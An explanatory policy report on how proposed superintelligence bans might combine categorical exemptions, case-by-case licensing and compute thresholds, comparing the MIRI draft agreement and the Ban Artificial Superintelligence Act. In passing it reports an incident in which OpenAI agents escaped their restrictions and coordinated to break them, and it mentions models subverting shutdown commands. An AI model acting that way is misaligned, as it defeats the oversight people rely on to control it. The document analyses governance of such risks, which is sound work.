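# Case-by-Case Licensing and Categorical Exemptions for AI Permitted Under a Superintelligence Ban

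## What exemptions and licenses do in a ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Its supporters fear that people would permanently lose control of such a system. So far these bans exist only as drafts and bills. Whoever writes one must also decide which AI stays legal, and there are two basic ways to do that. The law can exempt harmless kinds of AI that it describes in advance, or it can forbid all capable systems and let an official body license them individually, for instance once a developer has shown that a system is safe.

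### Why a ban needs a permitted side

A ban on superintelligence needs exceptions because nobody knows where superintelligence begins. If the threshold were known, a ban could leave everything below it legal. Because it isn't, drafters tend to forbid work that leads toward superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. The treaty draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it.

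A safety margin like that brings a good deal of ordinary AI under the prohibition, and a loose definition brings in more. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, counts as AI any artificial system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets", which includes spam filters. The draft does not ban superintelligence, but a ban on "advancing AI" that used such a broad definition would affect hospitals and banks.

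A ban on superintelligence might cover a protein-structure model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists otherwise have to work out the shape by slow laboratory methods. AlphaFold is better at this task than any human, but it cannot do others, such as planning, conversing or writing a program. So a ban cannot be about superhuman skill alone. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have outdone people at specialized tasks for decades, and that the hard legal problem is to say when improvement across a broad range of abilities becomes unacceptable.

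A medical imaging system that marks possible tumors on a scan can hurt someone by missing one. But medical device regulators already deal with that kind of harm, and it doesn't affect whether humanity keeps control of AI. Supporters of a ban want to keep systems like this one. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsors the American ban bill, acknowledges that AI has value in health care and scientific research. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, expressly permits medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

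General coding agents are the difficult case. A user gives one an instruction in plain language, and it writes software, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, with little supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Those companies build AI, so coding agents already help to make their successors. Their software skill also helps them get past restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. Exempting all "coding tools" would let through what the ban is meant to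 stop, and outlawing them all would take away software that programmers use every day, so somebody has to assess each system individually.

### The basic terms

A *categorical exemption* is a class of AI systems that the law defines in advance and that anyone may build without asking permission. A *license* is permission for a particular system, training run or developer. An authority, the *licensor*, reviews each case individually before the activity starts. It can grant or refuse a license, attach conditions to it and later revoke it.

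The *approval standard* is what an applicant must show to get a license, and it determines how strict licensing is. Licensing is little different from an exemption if applicants only have to fill in a form and pay a fee. It amounts to a ban if they must prove that the system can never escape human control and nobody knows how to produce such a proof. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, describe a demanding version they call approval regulation, in which the state requires a minimum set of experiments and the license depends partly or fully on them. The model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a simplistic copy of the FDA would be poorly suited to the risks of the most capable AI.

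Whether an exemption works depends on the property that defines the exempt class. One candidate is breadth. *Narrow AI* performs one task or works in one domain, like the protein model and the imaging system. *General-purpose AI* handles many kinds of task, and most coding agents run on a general-purpose model even if the seller advertises them only for programming. A Senate draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which covers chatbots rather than superintelligence, shows how a legislator might define breadth. Its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on topics "outside of a narrow specified purpose". The second condition depends on what the software can do, however it is labeled, so an airline's booking assistant might meet it but a coding agent that can also discuss virology would not.

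The other common property is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). S. 2938, a Senate bill for a federal testing program, draws its line there: in the text on the website of the U.S. Congress, an AI system is "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can work out the figure before a run begins:

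training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. For comparison, MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, beginning with GPT-4. Inspectors can check the number of operations used in training against chips and electricity bills, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

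### Four differences between the two forms

A developer can start work on a new system immediately, without government review, if it falls within an exemption. If it needs a license, work is illegal until the licensor grants one. A slow or understaffed agency therefore lets work go ahead unexamined under an exemption and holds it up under a license. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, reports that the American ban bill would halt advanced development until a new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Each month of delay in hiring would therefore lengthen the halt.

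Drafters can soften this default in either direction. An exemption covers only the systems it describes, so a system that nobody foresaw may fit no exempt class and fall under the ban. A licensing law can provide that an application is approved automatically if the licensor misses a deadline, which removes much of what makes a license strict.

Licenses and exemptions also place the burden of proof on different parties. A license applicant must show that the approval standard is met, and is refused if the evidence is thin. OpenAI accepted this principle on 30 November 2026, when it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Under an exemption, the developer does not have to show anything in advance. The government must prove that a system falls outside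 the exempt class, usually after the system is built and from records the developer holds. This difference matters a lot for AI because much of the evidence is unclear, and the side with the burden of proof loses unclear cases.

Under a licensing regime, the state must still prove that an AI system needed a license before it can punish someone for working on it without one. The law must therefore define which systems need a license, and the rest are in effect exempt. A law could avoid drawing this distinction only by requiring a license for all software.

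A third difference is timing. Lawmakers decide what to exempt when they write the law, and some of the systems they exempt may not exist yet. Given the four-year change in coding ability that Amodei describes, a class that looked harmless at the drafting stage could include quite different systems by the time a court reads the text. A licensor decides when the application arrives, with far more information. How much more depends on whether the license is required before training or before deployment. Before training, the licensor can review a plan, a dataset and a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Before deployment, the licensor can test the finished model, but if it is dangerous, it is already on the developer's machines. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the American bill would require companies to get authorization to develop advanced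 models and approval for each model before deployment.

Finally, exemptions and licenses differ in who decides whether a system is permitted. Legislators or treaty negotiators write an exemption, and the developer then decides whether its own system fits the definition. No official checks that decision unless somebody objects. Under licensing, the decision belongs to a specialist body that can demand documents and run tests, but the industry can lobby that body on every case.

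These four features usually occur together, but a drafter can separate them. Under the House version of the American bill, the head of the new department would adjust the bill's compute threshold every year. The default for smaller systems would stay the same, but an official would make part of the judgment in a yearly review, instead of Congress making all of it at enactment.

### Registration, audits and liability

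Debates about AI law often conflate licensing with tools that restrict developers much less. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate instruments and examines the technical and institutional feasibility of each. For a ban, the useful test is whether a developer must get approval before proceeding.

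Under a duty to register, the developer tells the government that a model exists, perhaps with some facts about it, and carries on without needing permission. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration of frontier models (the most capable of their time) as infrastructure that a state needs before it can make and apply rules. The line between registration and licensing is thin. An article in Lawfare describes a licensing system in which developers register with a government body, which then requires them to follow certain practices during training and deployment. Registration becomes a license once the body can refuse a registration and the developer must then stop.

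An audit duty requires a developer to let an independent examiner check a system against some benchmark. Under that duty alone, the developer may be free to ignore the examiner's report. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes what is in substance a license, because deployment would have to wait for the audit and a regulator could block any release that cannot meet the safety standard.

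A government veto over AI models falls short of licensing but is easily mistaken for it. In a legislative proposal published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under a veto, a model may go ahead if the government does nothing, unless the law also requires it to wait for approval. Adding that requirement would make a law far stricter, even if the tests stayed the same.

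Liability applies after someone has been harmed and sues, when a court can order the developer to pay. This threat may make developers careful, and no official has to predict the harm. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2024) argues that such reactive tools are inadequate even for today's commercial AI, because foreseeable harms have fallen on vulnerable people with little or no recourse, and it calls for quality controls before deployment. The objection is much stronger for superintelligence, because the harm that the ban is supposed to prevent could leave no working court, no solvent defendant and no living claimant.

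Liability can still be useful alongside a license. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that Amodei's proposal would keep companies liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the new safety rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers who volunteer, and that certified firms be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A developer who declined certification would forgo this protection but could keep building, whereas a developer without a license under a ban could not.

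### Why the question became practical in 2025 and 2026

For some years, AI licensing was mainly a subject for academic papers. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. MIRI's draft agreement followed in November. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had taken up the idea in bills. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a review process for advanced models, so it must address nearly every question about exemptions and licenses.

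Meanwhile, the American government had begun to review individual models without a ban. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing regime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes government pre-approval of AI, describes evaluation under the order as only "supposedly" voluntary.

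OpenAI and Amodei published proposals on 30 November that moved the two companies closer to mandatory limits, though not to a ban. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied the same night that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". TechRadar notes that OpenAI's limits would rise as safety techniques improve. Sanders instead wants a permanent prohibition and intends to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

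## Choosing between a fixed category and individual approval

Whoever drafts the next version of the American bill will have to decide how much to specify in the text and how much to leave to officials. Legal scholars have studied this choice since the 1970s as one between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, someone decides what is allowed when applying it to a particular driver and road.

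A categorical exemption is a rule. If Congress exempted every model trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, a developer could calculate whether its model qualified. Licensing usually works through a standard, because the licensor has to judge whether a particular system is "reasonably safe". It could also work through a rule, if the licensor ran a fixed list of tests and approved whatever passed. The theory of rules and standards therefore applies both to defining the exempt class and to deciding how much judgment to leave the licensor over systems outside it.

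### Three kinds of cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the choice of how precise to make a law as a problem of minimizing costs. A precise law is cheaper to apply, and it deters better because people know what it forbids. But it gives the wrong result in unusual cases and goes out of date sooner.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the two terms more narrowly, as differing only in whether the law's content is set before people act (rules) or afterwards (standards). He then compares the costs of making, complying with and enforcing each.

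Rules usually take more work to write than standards such as "reasonably safe," which require no research. To exempt a class of AI, someone has to find out which systems are harmless and describe them so that nothing dangerous fits the description. In a treaty, dozens of governments then have to agree on the wording.

Standards cost more to comply with than fixed rules. A developer can look up a number, but has to predict how an official or a court will interpret a vague phrase, and usually pays lawyers to help. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply learn how it applies to them. Developers who can't find out will guess, so some will build systems the law is meant to prohibit and others will drop harmless projects.

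Standards also take more work to enforce than rules. A court applying a rule only has to check a fact, but a court applying a standard must first work out what the law required, in every case.

Lawmakers pay the cost of making a rule once, while the other two costs recur. Kaplow therefore puts most weight on how often a law will apply. A rule is worth writing when

number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

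Suppose that defining a class of harmless AI costs $60 million in research, and that using the definition to settle a system's status saves a $2 million review. The definition pays for itself after 30 systems.

The cases must also be similar enough for one definition to settle many of them. If every system differed in the ways that matter, drafters would need a separate rule for each. They would also spend much of their research on systems that nobody ends up building, whereas an official who waits for applications studies only systems that somebody wants to build.

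On Kaplow's reasoning, a fixed category suits small AI models and individual judgment suits the largest ones. The model-sharing site Hugging Face passed two million hosted models in 2025, and a great many of them are small variations on one another. No agency could study them individually, and there would be little point. By contrast, the estimate MIRI cites puts only about 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. These are expensive, and each generation can do things the previous one could not. Coding agents are harder to place because they are numerous and built alike but differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

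### Over- and under-inclusion

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as a generalization that stands in for a purpose. In his example, a restaurant bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban is over-inclusive because it excludes quiet dogs that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it does not cover customers who shout.

A ban on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Its purpose is to keep AI under human control, but it would forbid a huge weather model that can only forecast storms, and permit a smaller model that a better training method had made good at planning and hacking. (The terms are reversed for an exemption, which is over-inclusive if it lets the dangerous small model through.) Permitting the smaller model is a far worse mistake, because it could bring about the loss of control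 that the ban exists to prevent, whereas forbidding the weather model would make storm warnings somewhat less accurate.

Schauer argues that a rule is only a rule if people follow it even where it serves its purpose badly. An official who sets it aside in those cases is deciding case by case. This is a problem for anyone who wants both the certainty of a fixed category and the freedom to correct its mistakes as they turn up. Schauer accepts the mistakes because a rule limits the damage bad decision-makers can do, though it also restricts good ones. A fixed compute limit would stop a wise licensor from approving the weather model, but it would also stop a licensor who had grown too close to the industry from approving the next flagship model. So the case for a rule gets stronger the less a drafter trusts the people who will be in office in ten years.

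Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, restates a point from his earlier article that how detailed a law is and when its details are decided are separate questions. A fixed category can include detailed conditions on compute, subject area, internet access and the ability to write software, and a licensor can use a test as crude as refusing everything above one benchmark score. People tend to compare a simple rule with a detailed standard, and then attribute the benefits of the detail to its being decided later. On this view, a longer definition may be enough to fix an exemption that lets dangerous systems through, without a licensor. That works only if the drafters know which details matter, and for systems that don't exist yet they often won't.

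Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, looks for ways to soften the choice. He favors rules that assign entitlements and let people adapt the outcome privately. For AI, such a rule could cap the world's total training compute and let companies trade allowances. Trading makes sense for a pollutant that does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but it would suit this ban poorly because the richest company could buy up the allowances for one enormous training run, which the ban is meant to prevent. Sunstein also defends open revision, in which officials and citizens make rules less rigid by accepted means. The yearly adjustment of the compute threshold in the House version of the American bill is similar, although officials can use such a power to loosen a threshold as well as tighten it.

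In *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein objects that when judges rule narrowly on the facts in front of them, they leave everybody else to work out what the law is, and their rulings may produce more errors. He sees no general reason to prefer either narrow rulings or rules. Similarly, a licensor that approved each model "on its facts" without giving reasons would leave the next applicant to work out the standard, with nothing to learn from earlier decisions.

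### A license comes before the act

Kaplow's conclusions apply only partly to licensing. In his comparison, a standard gets its content after someone has acted, typically when a court rules on the act, whereas a licensor applies its standard before the applicant may start.

Individual approval removes one of the main drawbacks of standards. A driver has to guess what a judge will later call reasonable, but a licensed developer knows before training that it has permission. Developers still face uncertainty before the licensor decides. A company may spend a year and many millions preparing a training run that the licensor then refuses, and some will not try because of that risk.

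Licensing also takes much more work than an ordinary standard. Hardly any drivers end up in court, so courts have to decide what "reasonable" means only in the few disputed cases. A licensor has to examine every application, including the obviously harmless ones. If a class is large and mostly harmless, Kaplow's point about frequency therefore favors a rule over a license even more strongly than it favors a rule over a standard that courts apply afterwards.

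The licensor also has less information than a court. A judge who rules after an accident knows what the driver did and who got hurt, but a licensor has to predict the harm, even when it can test a finished model.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons to regulate before harm occurs: the party that causes it may be unable to pay, or may never face a lawsuit. It weighs these against the expense of regulating and the fact that private parties often know more about their own risks than a regulator does. Both reasons for regulating apply fully to a superintelligence, but developers know far more about their models than any agency does. Licensing reduces this problem by putting the burden of proof on the applicant, which has to reveal what it knows to get approval, though it has no reason to volunteer information that would lead to a rejection.

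### Advice written for frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, applies the distinction to the most capable general-purpose models. It treats rules and principles (its term for broad standards) as the ends of a scale. "AI systems should be safe and secure" would be near the principles end, while a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a specific published protocol would be near the rules end.

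The paper examines how specific each requirement should be, at most, and who should set the details. A legislature might write only the broad duty and leave the details to a regulator, a standards body or the developer. The paper applies this analysis to nine safety practices, including dangerous-capability evaluations, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), monitoring for misuse, and labels for AI-generated material.

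It recommends starting with broad principles, having a regulator closely watch how developers carry them out, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and moving toward specific rules over time. Its reasoning is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work best, so a detailed rule written now could force companies to do the wrong thing or reduce compliance to a formality.

This is good advice for an approval standard, at least in the first years. It is weaker as advice about the exempt class, because the paper deals with how developers who are allowed to build a system should behave, while an exemption determines who needs permission at all. If that boundary is vague, developers have to interpret it themselves, and they have an interest in reading it generously. The advice also assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They may be, but under a ban, letting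 applicants define "safe" comes close to letting them set the standard for their own approval.

Work published since then mostly addresses fixed categories. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a review that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy". They want lawmakers to say what a threshold is for before choosing the number. They also want a procedure for changing the number, or for replacing the measure if, for example, training compute no longer reflects what models can do. That is sensible, but it is in tension with Schauer's reason for having rules, because a threshold that officials can easily revise restrains them less. The recommendations were meant for lighter duties, such as disclosure and incident reporting, where a wrong number does limited harm and officials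 can fix it the next year.

On individual review, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an outside expert can establish about a leading AI company. It ranks audits in four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies a good deal on what the company provides. An auditor can rule out important deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. An accurate conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A licensor with legal powers could demand more access than a hired auditor gets today, but it would still face most of the same technical limits, which affect how many dangerous systems it would approve by mistake.

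### A worked example

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. None of its numbers come from data.

Suppose developers propose 1,000 AI systems a year, and 10 of them are dangerous, but nobody can tell in advance which. A drafter has written a category that would exempt 900 of the systems, including 3 of the dangerous ones. The other 100 include the remaining 7 dangerous systems. A licensor can review a system for $2 million. It wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous systems and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Blocking a harmless system costs society $10 million.

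The drafter could exempt the 900 and ban the 100. She could scrap the category and license all 1,000 individually. Or she could exempt the 900 and license the 100. The results are yearly averages, hence the fractions:

| | Exempt 900, ban 100 | License all 1,000 | Exempt 900, license 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems released | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Harmless systems blocked | 93 | 49.5 | 4.65 |
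| Loss from blocked systems | $930 million | $495 million | $46.5 million |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $2 billion | $200 million |

Exempting 900 systems and licensing 100 appears by far the cheapest option, but it releases the largest number of dangerous systems. These include all 3 in the exempt class and an average of 0.7 of the other 7, which the licensor fails to catch.

Licensing all 1,000 systems is better than exempting 900 if a dangerous release does more than about $833 million of harm on average. Reviewing the 900 would cost an extra $1.8 billion, and the licensor would wrongly refuse about 45 harmless systems, at a loss of about $450 million. In return, it would catch 2.7 more dangerous systems a year. Dividing the total of about $2.25 billion by 2.7 gives the $833 million threshold.

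The $833 million threshold is fairly low. In recent years, American transport regulators have valued preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so $833 million corresponds to about 60 deaths. On these numbers, anyone who thinks a dangerous system could cause a disaster on the scale of a plane crash should prefer to license all 1,000.

How well the category is defined matters just as much. If the exempt class contained only 1 dangerous system instead of 3, reviewing the whole class would catch 0.9 of a system a year, and the break-even figure would rise to about $2.5 billion. Up to a point, a drafter can therefore spend money on a better definition instead of more reviews, or the reverse.

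### How good the reviewers have to be

The least certain number in the example is the 10% rate of false approval. Nobody has measured such a rate for AI, and the limits that Brundage and colleagues describe are a reason to doubt that it would be low. Licensing everything loses its advantage if the licensor wrongly approves 30% of dangerous systems, because it then lets through 3 of the 10, as many as a regime that exempts the 900, bans the rest and reviews nothing. Above 30%, licensing everything releases more dangerous systems than that regime and also costs $2 billion a year in reviews.

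A flat ban on the 100 becomes attractive well before that point. It is never the cheapest of the three options when reviewers have a 10% error rate, but at 20% it is cheapest whenever a dangerous release costs between about $490 million and $1.6 billion. The case for individual approval therefore depends on reviewers making few errors. A drafter who expects their error rate to rise, as it can when a licensor is under pressure to approve, has a reason to ban the riskiest systems outright.

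A licensor could approve well over 30% of dangerous applications without anyone noticing. If there are 10 dangerous applications a year, a licensor that approves 30% of them on average will still approve at most one in about 15% of years by chance. To notice, people would also have to find out later which applications were dangerous, and a model can be in use for a long time before its capabilities become clear.

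### What the example leaves out

The example treats the harm from each dangerous release as something that can be added to other harms. That doesn't work for an irreversible loss of control, because there would be no later years to average it against. Suppose each dangerous release had a 1% chance of ending in such a catastrophe. Over twenty years, exempting 900 and licensing 100 would carry a 52% chance of at least one catastrophe. Licensing everything would reduce that to 18%, which is still far more than most people would accept.

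Very large losses also make the exempt class much harder to justify. At $1 trillion per dangerous release, exempting a class is better than banning it outright only if fewer than about one system in 100,000 is dangerous, because each harmless system is worth just $10 million. In the invented class, one in 300 is dangerous. No track record could establish a rate as low as one in 100,000, because 95% confidence would require roughly 300,000 systems in a row without a dangerous one, which would take over three centuries at 900 systems a year. An exemption therefore needs an argument based on how the systems work. Such an argument can be made for a protein-structure model, which has no means of acting on anything, but it would be much harder to make for a general coding agent.

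The example also assumes that developers propose the same systems whatever the law says, but in practice they would redesign some to fit the exemption. If they did this with 3 of the 7 dangerous systems outside the category, the exempt class would contain 6 dangerous systems, and licensing everything would pay off once a dangerous release cost about $420 million, half the earlier figure. Developers can also game licensing by changing a few details after a refusal and applying again. If each review independently had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, four attempts would give it a 34% chance of approval, above the 30% at which licensing everything stops being safer than a category with a ban. A licensor that kept track of its refusals would wrongly approve fewer such systems. Some developers would also build in secret or move abroad, which weakens all three regimes and probably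 weakens the strictest most.

Finally, the numbers in this example are fixed, but a real licensor would learn more about which systems are dangerous with each review. After a few years of reviewing all 1,000, it might find that 600 belong to a type that has never caused concern, for reasons it now understands, and it could exempt that type. An exemption produces no such information unless developers have to report what they build, and a flat ban produces none about the systems it forbids. This favors starting with more review than the costs alone would justify. But AI also changes over time. If the number of dangerous systems in the invented class doubled every year, it would go from 3 to 12 in two years, more than the 10 that were dangerous among all 1,000 systems at the start.

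## Tiers that combine exemptions, licenses and a ban

Most proposed bans are tiered, exempting small systems, licensing larger ones and banning anything above that. The thresholds differ widely, with official review starting at 10²² operations of training compute in MIRI's draft agreement and at 10²⁵ in the American bill.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) divides training runs into three tiers. Anyone may do a run below 10²² operations without approval or monitoring. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval, and inspectors monitor it. The agreement forbids runs above 10²⁴.

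The ceiling for post-training, the further training of an existing model, is lower, at 10²³ operations. A little post-training can make a strong model much more capable, so a higher ceiling would let developers keep improving the models they have.

The ban would stop companies from training new models on the scale of those already in use, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though people could keep using both. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B.

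A developer seeking approval for a middle-tier run gives the agreement's technical body its code, data and a compute estimate. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then agree on site, according to MIRI. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the training if they look alarming. Inspectors also check that the developer uses only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist, and no new algorithms. Much of this review therefore consists of checking methods against a list, which is closer to applying a rule than to judging whether the model is safe.

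The technical body may also authorize special training runs, such as medical ones. Some biologists would need this authorization to train a model like ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. ESM3 works only with proteins, but its training took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. A developer could repeat the training run for the 2021 version of AlphaFold without permission, since it took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

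Article VIII also restricts research, because better algorithms could raise capabilities without any increase in compute. It covers more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials could prohibit such research or allow it under review. Other research stays legal, and the article expressly permits narrow applications, including industrial automation. That permission is a categorical exemption, but its limits are unclear. A better way to train a medical imaging model might work just as well on a chatbot, and officials would have to decide whether to classify the research by its purpose or its method.

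*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, uses the same numerical limits but a more lenient license. A training run in the middle tier is approved automatically if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period repeatedly, so the clause mainly protects developers whose applications the agency overlooks. The treaty is stricter about violations. It presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so governments do not have to prove intent.

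### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill has a single compute threshold. The Standard reports that the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, before any yearly adjustment. Systems trained with less compute need no license.

During the pause, while the new department is being set up, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. (Fine-tuning is post-training on a small, specialized dataset.) Unless the clause has an exception for repairs, it would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a developer to modify such a model. But it would still be hiring staff during the pause, so it might not be ready to give such orders.

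The two reviews follow the pause, one before development and one before deployment. A company could pay for an authorized training run and then fail the second review. But refusal need not be the only alternative to approval, since Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also has the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands.

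The ban on superintelligence is permanent and applies at any level of compute. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar gave two examples of capabilities the bill would halt: developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of humans. Taken strictly, the second example could cover today's coding agents.

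A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations needs no license but is still subject to the prohibitions. Its developer may discover a forbidden capability only after training. The longest prison terms are for people who act recklessly, which gives some protection to a developer who tested carefully and did not expect the capability.

### Other ways to draw the tiers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Later proposals added other ways to classify AI systems.

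In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems into tiers by how strong they are in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Systems weak in all three properties have no requirements to meet. A developer may freely train a system strong in one, but might have to justify its safety before deployment, depending on the use. If a system is strong in two, the developer must register it, and needs a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and independent audits before deployment. For a system strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts.

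Aguirre also bans any model that uses more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second when it runs, until governments jointly lift the cap. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. His tiers work better for models that a pure compute threshold handles poorly, since a huge weather model is strong in at most one property and a general coding agent is strong in two or three. But someone has to decide what counts as strong, and for the top tier the developer has to know whether a model will qualify before it exists.

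*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A company would need separate licenses to train a model above the national regulator's compute threshold, to run a large data center, and to build on an approved model in a way that greatly increases its capabilities. The plan also bans certain capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems and the ability to break out of a controlled environment. Separate licenses would let the regulator catch a dangerous addition to a harmless model, which a single check at training would miss.

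The British bill that Perrigo reported would matter mostly for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

### Four training runs under both texts

The table applies the MIRI draft and the House version of the American bill to four runs. The times assume 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Training run | Time on 1,000 chips | MIRI draft | American bill |
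|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²² | 1.4 days | Needs approval and monitoring | No license needed |
| 5 × 10²³ | 2 weeks | Needs approval and monitoring; forbidden if it is post-training | No license needed |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 months | Forbidden without special authorization | No license needed |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 years | Forbidden without special authorization | Forbidden during the pause; afterwards needs authorization, then approval to deploy |

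The disagreement is clearest for the third run, which MIRI's draft forbids but the American bill lets a developer start without telling anyone. The bill's compute threshold has no effect until the fourth run.

Scher and colleagues want to freeze general capabilities worldwide, possibly for decades, and they set their threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. The American bill instead stops the largest developers for a time and then lets them continue under supervision, so it makes sense to begin near the level of the most capable models and leave smaller firms alone. A purely American license at 10²² would also burden many small developers while their foreign competitors carried on.

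MIRI's draft is sometimes more lenient than the American bill, because the two texts measure different things. MIRI's post-training limit applies to the operations in the new run, while the American threshold, as The Standard describes it, depends on how much compute went into the system. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A hospital that fine-tuned it on patient letters might need only a millionth as many, well below 10²², so MIRI's draft would not require approval. Under the American bill, the same fine-tuning would be illegal during the pause because the model would count as an advanced system.

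### Why a fixed number loosens

Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A threshold that stays at the same number therefore permits more capable models every year. If efficiency improves at a steady rate,

equivalent compute at the start = threshold × (yearly gain)^(number of years)

If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations will do after three years what a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same run will do what one of 2.2 × 10²⁶ did. The exempt tier also loosens. MIRI's draft lets anyone carry out a run of 10²² operations unobserved, but after three years of sixfold gains, that run would match one of 2.2 × 10²⁴ today, which the draft forbids.

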